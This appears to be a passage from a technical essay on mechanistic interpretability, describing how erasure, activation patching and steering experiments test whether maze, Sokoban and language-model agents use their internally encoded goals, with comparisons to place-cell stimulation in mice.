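Later layers can quickly rebuild what an edit removes. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. After one more attention sub-layer, which combines information from different positions, a linear probe could decode this measure nearly as well as without the erasure. The edit had removed the linear code, but the network could form a new one from the information that remained.

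The erasure also affected probes for redshift, which astronomers use to estimate distance. Their score fell by 0.105 after the first block of layers but only by 0.054 at the end of the encoder, where a control edit reduced it by 0.011. The network recovered about half of the initial loss, so an investigator who measured only the final output would have underestimated the initial disruption.

In other cases, a backup pathway already carries a separate copy of the goal. Suppose a later unit adds the goal signals from two pathways, but its output cannot exceed 1. If each signal is 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. Testing the pathways one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The investigator has to remove the goal from several pathways at once to find such backups.

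A backup may also be inactive until the main pathway fails. For example, the main pathway may normally suppress a later unit that also responds to the goal. When the investigator removes the goal from the main pathway, the later unit becomes active and replaces the missing signal within the same forward pass (the single run of the network that produces an action). The investigator can detect this by repeating the removal while holding the later unit at its value from an ordinary run in the same maze. If the agent now stops responding to the goal, it normally depends on the main pathway.

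Some compensation happens without a dedicated backup. Many networks rescale a layer's activity to a fixed overall size before the next computation. Suppose the activity has a length of 4, including a main goal signal of 3 and a weaker copy of 1. Deleting the main signal reduces the length to 2.65, so rescaling makes the weaker copy about 51% stronger. Reusing the scaling factor from the run without the deletion removes this effect.

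Unlike Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys, a network with fixed weights cannot learn to compensate over hundreds of trials, but one that is still training may be able to. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that a network trained with a fixed eraser can move the information into directions the eraser does not cover. Its method therefore refits the eraser after every five passes through the training data. An investigator who removes goal information from an agent that is still learning should also refit the eraser periodically and record the effect on the first episodes separately.

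### When goal-directed choices disappear

If the agent stops responding to the cheese and also starts walking into walls, the edit may just have damaged the network. If matched random removals cause the same loss, there is no reason to attribute it to removing the goal information. But if the agent ignores the cheese and still walks normally, fresh probes can't decode the goal, and the random removals do little harm, then the removed activity very likely helps the agent respond to the goal.

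This still doesn't establish that the agent uses the location it encodes. Suppose a channel has a value of 1 at the cheese's square and 0 elsewhere, and the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 25 squares. Erasing the cheese's location with LEACE leaves a value of 0.04 in every square. If later units respond only to values above 0.2, they receive the same signal as in a maze without cheese, and the agent may fall back on walking to the corner. This could happen because the agent uses the channel to locate the cheese, or because a clear cheese signal switches off its tendency to go to the corner while another pathway supplies the location. Writing a different location into the channel would distinguish the two, since the agent should go to the new location only in the first case.

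## Changing the represented goal

Removing goal information can show that an agent needs it, but an agent can fail to reach its goal for many reasons. A more direct test is to replace the goal encoded in the agent's activity with a different one, leave the input unchanged, and see whether the agent goes to the new place. If there are 25 possible squares, an edit that only disrupts the network is unlikely to send the agent to the square the investigator chose, and very unlikely to do so for several squares in turn. The test also matches the strict sense of use, which compares an edit to the encoding with a real change of goal.

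For example, let m again be the logarithm of the probability of going right divided by the probability of going left. Suppose m is −2 when the cheese is on the left and rises to 2 when the investigator moves it to the right. If the investigator instead leaves the cheese on the left but writes the right-hand location into a layer's activity, and m rises to 0.8, then the edit has raised m by 2.8, which is 70% of the 4-unit effect of moving the cheese. The investigator can write the location by activation patching, which copies activity from a run with the cheese on the right, or by steering, which adds a vector such as f(g₂) − f(g₁).

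### Stimulating place cells in mice

Neuroscientists have run a similar test on the hippocampus, where neurons called place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues trained mice to run along a 2-meter virtual track (*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, 2020). The mice earned sugar water by waiting for three seconds in a reward zone and licking at least three times.

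The researchers recorded about 600 neurons in each session and identified the place cells that normally fired in the reward zone. They then used light to activate these cells while the mouse was still near the middle of the track. Only about 15 of the cells responded on average, but the mice licked more at that point, as they normally did in the reward zone. When the researchers instead activated cells that normally fired near the start of the track, the mice licked no more than usual and spent more time beyond the reward zone, as if they had not recognized it.

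General excitation of the hippocampus does not explain these results, because activating a larger number of non-place cells had neither effect. The light also evoked less activity on average than the cells produced naturally. Cells that simply triggered licking could explain the first result, but not why stimulating start-zone cells made mice overshoot.

Place cells mainly encode where the animal is, so Robinson and colleagues changed a represented position rather than a represented goal. The mice also learned during the experiment. In later trials they slowed down before the stimulation started, and afterward many place cells fired in different locations than before. An artificial network with fixed weights avoids this complication.

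### Writing a location into the maze network

The maze agent allows a test on a goal. In the experiment that swapped its 11 cheese-tracking channels (out of 128), the most probable move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. Mini and colleagues also ran a control with 11 other channels, chosen at random, and measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

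| Source of the swapped activity | Channels that track the cheese | Other channels |
|---|---|---|
| A maze with its cheese in the same place | 0.88% | 0.60% |
| Any maze | 1.26% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese location could differ. These results were somewhat weaker than the researchers had expected. One reason is that these mazes have no loops, so moving the cheese changes the correct next step only at squares on the path between its old and new locations.

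Swapping the agent's activity can change its move without sending it toward the encoded place. When the swapped-in activity came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues also changed the represented location by hand. Each channel is a grid of activations that covers the whole maze. When they set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, the agent often went toward the corresponding part of the maze, even when the cheese was somewhere else.

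To measure this, they removed the cheese and made each open square the target in turn. For each target, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along the shortest path from the start. In 13-by-13 mazes, this path probability averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. Putting real cheese on the target square gave higher values than either edit.

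These path probabilities can be much higher than the agent's chance of walking straight to the target. If an agent is certain to take 18 steps of a 20-step path correctly but has only a 5% chance of taking each of the other two, its path probability is 0.74, although it walks straight to the target only once in 400 attempts. The comparisons with the unedited agent and with real cheese are therefore more informative than the values. Editing raised the path probability for targets both near the agent's usual path to the top-right corner and far from it, but the agent was still less likely to reach the distant targets.

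Another experiment used a "cheese vector", the activity with the cheese present minus the activity in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector greatly reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, and in many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, which suggests that the vector encodes cheese at a particular place rather than a general attraction to cheese. That would explain why only subtraction worked, since adding the vector supplies no new location and later units may already be responding to the cheese as strongly as they can.

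### How an encoded goal can lose to the corner

An agent can encode the cheese's location, respond to it and still walk to the corner. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of turning toward the cheese and toward the corner is the cheese's pull minus the corner's pull. The corner's pull is always 2, while the cheese's pull is 3 when it is near and 1 when it is far away:

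| Cheese | Cheese's pull minus corner's pull | Probability of turning toward the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 73% |
| Far | −1 | 27% |
| None | −2 | 12% |

The distant cheese raises the probability of turning toward it from 12% to 27%, but the corner remains the more likely destination. An investigator who recorded only the most probable move would wrongly conclude that the distant cheese had no effect.

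The evidence from the maze agent is consistent with this. In Mini and colleagues' regression, the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was farther from the decision square or from the top-right corner. They also made a "top-right vector" by comparing the agent's activity in a maze before and after they opened a path farther into the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate.

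The effect of an edit should therefore be compared with the effect of real cheese in the same place. If the agent ignores cheese in the bottom-right corner, it should also ignore a cheese signal that the investigator writes there. If it goes to real cheese in a location but not to a signal written for that location, the edit has missed something that the agent uses.

### Rewriting planned routes in Sokoban

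*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports much higher success rates, but for edits to planned moves rather than to a goal. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe can instead predict that the agent will never do so again.

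The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The researchers tested 200 levels in which the agent itself had a choice of routes and 200 in which a box did. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length:

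| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edit marked only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest itself. It also had to finish the puzzle, which a badly damaged network could not do. The results are therefore strong evidence that the encoded plan influences the agent's actions.

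The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success also varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 37.9 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one set succeeded in more than half of the levels. An investigator who tried a single random vector could easily get a misleading baseline. The result is clearest for the box routes in layer 3, where the success rate was 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for the random vectors.

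These edits changed the route the agent or a box would take, but the boxes still had to end up on the same targets. To test the goal in the same way, researchers would erase one target from the agent's activity, write it in at an empty square, and check whether the agent pushes a box there.

### Patching one layer or every layer of GPT-OSS-20B

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the researchers tried to redirect the language model whose maps they had decoded. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They kept only pairs in which the model chose an optimal move in both grids. Then they copied activity from one run into the other at one of four places: the text of the whole grid, the changed cells alone, the boundary just before the model's reasoning,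 or the boundary just after it.

Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. According to the study's appendix, patching all layers at once always changed it, but the main text reports this only for patches at the grid's text or at the token just before the action. In a control where both grids required the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply scramble the model's output.

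If the 456 runs were independent, the true rate of changes would be below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. But the researchers tried only three layers, one at a time, and there are several reasons why such patches could fail even if the model uses the goal:

- Text after the grid can collect information about the grid in every layer. If the investigator patches the grid's activity only in layer 15, the later text has already received information about the original grid in earlier layers.
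- A patch at the boundary before the reasoning leaves the grid itself unchanged, so the model can read the original goal again.
- If the original reasoning stays in place and names a move, the patch also has to outweigh that text.
- The model is often almost certain of its move after reasoning. If the original move has a probability of 99.9%, a patch could lower the logarithm of its odds from 6.9 to 1.9 and still leave it with a probability of 87%.

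The null result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the goal, and the model's moves on the two grids suggest that it uses it. But the result does weaken the case that the model uses the particular activity the probe read. The researchers had decoded their maps from layer 15 at the boundary before the reasoning. Replacing all the activity there replaced whatever goal information the probe had found, yet the model made the same move.

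Patching the activity of the entire grid in every layer amounts to replacing the input, so success shows only that the model responds to the grid. In a model of this kind, the activity at each position in the text depends only on that position and earlier ones, and the instructions before the grid were the same in both runs. All the later text therefore receives exactly what it would have received from the other grid. Patching only the changed cells in every layer is nearly equivalent, but the rest of the grid may still contain traces of the original goal.

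Patching every layer at the token just before the action amounts to replacing the output. The model calculates the probabilities of its next token from the last layer's activity at that position, so copying this activity also copies the answer, and would do so even if the model had chosen its move at random.

Tests between these extremes are more informative. An investigator could patch blocks of neighboring layers to find the smallest block that redirects the model. Better still, the patch could replace only the part of the activity that changes with the goal, f(g₂) − f(g₁). The investigator should let the model write its reasoning again after the patch and record the change in probabilities as well as the chosen move.

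### Controlling hidden subgoals

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) both decoded and controlled subgoals in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visited colored squares in a certain order. The training data did not include the agents' goals, so a network had to infer them from the agents' movements. In a grid world with four possible subgoals, linear probes decoded the subgoal with about 30% accuracy in early layers and about 50% around the middle of the network.

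The researchers then trained a separate controller for each subgoal. A controller changes the activity e at one layer to e + Ue, where U is a matrix. Switching the controllers on in the right order led the network through longer sequences of subgoals, in combinations absent from its training. The controllers worked best around the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the subgoals from later layers. By the last layers, the network may already have turned the subgoal into a choice of the next step.

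This shows that a fairly simple edit can make the network pursue a subgoal, but not that the edit works through the information that the probe reads. Kobayashi and colleagues trained the controllers to produce the right actions, and such training can result in any change to the activity that produces those actions. A further check would be to switch on a controller and see whether the probe's estimate changes to the same subgoal. A second would be to steer along the difference in average activity between two subgoals and see whether the actions change in the same way.

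They also trained a network to discover controllers without any subgoal labels, and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. They collected internal codes that were active when the robot reached a certain color, then switched them on in other layouts. A code for going to blue raised the success rate from 23% to 36%. In another test, the robot had to go from one color to a second that had never directly followed the first in training, and switching on a code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. The robot still failed most of the time, but the same code worked where the robot had to make different movements to reach the color, which is hard to explain as a preference for one fixed movement.

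### Edits that activate a dormant pathway

An edit can have the expected effect by activating a pathway that normally plays no part in the behavior. Suppose unit 1 is −1 when the goal is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, but later stages ignore it. Unit 2 is always 0 in ordinary runs, but raising it would make the agent turn right. The activity is therefore (−1, 0) in a left-goal run and (1, 0) in a right-goal run. An investigator patches from the right-goal run into the left-goal run along the direction that weights both units equally. The runs differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along that direction is (1, 1). Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This raises unit 2, so the agent turns right, although neither unit carries goal information to the action in ordinary runs.

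Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They found an example in the language model GPT-2, which had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They searched for a direction that, when patched, changed the model's preference, and found one in a layer that contributes little to the task. They also found a direction that does represent the relevant information, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that patches to the residual stream, the running vector that layers add to, are less prone to the problem.

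In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for such illusions also rejects directions that a network plainly uses. The test removes the part of the direction that later stages ignore, then patches along what remains. If the effect becomes much smaller, the direction counts as illusory.

Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The third value carries the signal and the second is dormant. Wu and colleagues calculate that the test reduces the effect of patching the third value to 20%, so it would reject the direction that the network uses. They calculate that 40% of the effect remains for an illusory direction that combines the first two values, so the test ranks the illusory direction above the one the network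 uses.

These figures depend, however, on whether the directions are rescaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not scale it back to its original length, though they note that the original code does. Rescaling restores 100% of the effect for both directions, whereas they expected it to reduce the effect further. Both directions then pass the test, so neither version of the test can identify the illusory direction in this network.

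They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In the relevant layers, patching produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how far a patch shifted the model's preference between the two names, and a large shift can leave the answer unchanged.

Wu and colleagues argue that such effects are real rather than illusions. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the network can do. But whether an agent uses an encoded goal depends on what happens in ordinary runs, so a pathway that only the investigator's edit activates is not evidence that the agent uses the goal.

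Steering along f(g₂) − f(g₁) helps avoid the problem. In the two-unit example, this difference is (2, 0), so steering along it leaves unit 2 unchanged and has no effect on the agent. The risk is greater when the investigator searches for whichever direction changes behavior most. Mini and colleagues chose their 11 channels for what they tracked, not for their effect on the agent's moves, so a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation for the 40%.

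The effects of two groups of channels may still normally cancel each other out. To check, the investigator can run the same maze with the cheese in two places, then patch the 11 channels alone, the other 117 alone, and all 128 together. If m changes by 3, 1 and 4 respectively, the 11 channels supply most of the normal response. If it changes by 3, −3 and 0, the 11 channels have an effect that the other 117 normally cancel. In a nonlinear network, the changes from patching each group separately need not add up exactly to the change from patching both.

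### Edits outside the normal range

Large edits can push activity into patterns that the network never produces on its own. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 because it redirected the agent well, so its success alone doesn't show how the channel works at ordinary values. Smaller edits to several channels worked better than larger edits to one, which is reassuring, but the investigator should also plot the effect against the size of the edit. If an edit the size of a natural change in the goal signal produces most of the effect of moving the cheese, the agent probably responds to that signal in ordinary runs. If nothing happens until the edit is five times that size, the result is weak evidence about normal behavior.

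Each unit can stay within its usual range while the combination is still abnormal. In agent A from the read-out model, moving the goal by one square raises both units by 1, and the units have a correlation of 0.8 when the goal is fixed. Raising unit 1 by 2 and leaving unit 2 alone moves the probe's estimate by the same one square. One can measure how unusual the result is by its distance from the average activity for the new goal:

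distance = √((r′ − f(g₂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r′ − f(g₂)))

Editing only unit 1, starting from the average activity for the old goal, gives a distance of 3.2, compared with about 1.4 for a typical run. Raising both units by 1 gives a distance of 0.

Writing a new goal without erasing the old one can also create an abnormal pattern. If the real cheese remains in the picture, the maze agent's channels may show two pieces of cheese, which it never encountered in training. Adding f(g₂) − f(g₁) removes the signal for the old location and adds one for the new location.

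The comparison edits should be as natural as the goal edit. Random vectors of the same length, which the Sokoban experiment used, often point in directions in which the activity hardly varies. Activity from a run with the same goal but different walls is a closer match. The 11% baseline in the maze experiment is of this kind.

### Edits that favor an action instead of a goal

Steering may also make the agent more likely to turn right without changing where it is trying to go. At a junction where the new goal is on the right, both kinds of edit have the same effect. They come apart in mazes where walls force the agent to take a different route:

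| Maze, with a goal written on the right | If the edit changed the goal | If the edit only favors turning right |
|---|---|---|
| The route starts to the right | The agent turns right | The agent turns right |
| The route starts to the left and goes around a wall | The agent turns left | The agent turns right |
| A new wall blocks the route halfway | The agent turns back and finds another way | The agent keeps trying to go right |

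The investigator should test several target locations in each maze and start the agent from several squares. If the edit changed the goal, the agent should go to the target from every starting square, as it would go to real cheese. An edit that favors one direction will bring the agent closer to some targets and take it farther from others.

The maze agent partly passes this test. Mini and colleagues wrote a target on every open square, and the path to each target had its own sequence of turns, so a fixed preference for one direction could not explain why the edits worked in different parts of the maze. However, targets far from the path to the corner were harder to reach, so it is unclear how much of the success came from pushing the agent along a route it already tended to take. Comparing written targets with real cheese at the same distant squares could settle this. A further test would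 block the agent's route after it sets out, using mazes with loops so that there is another way to the goal.
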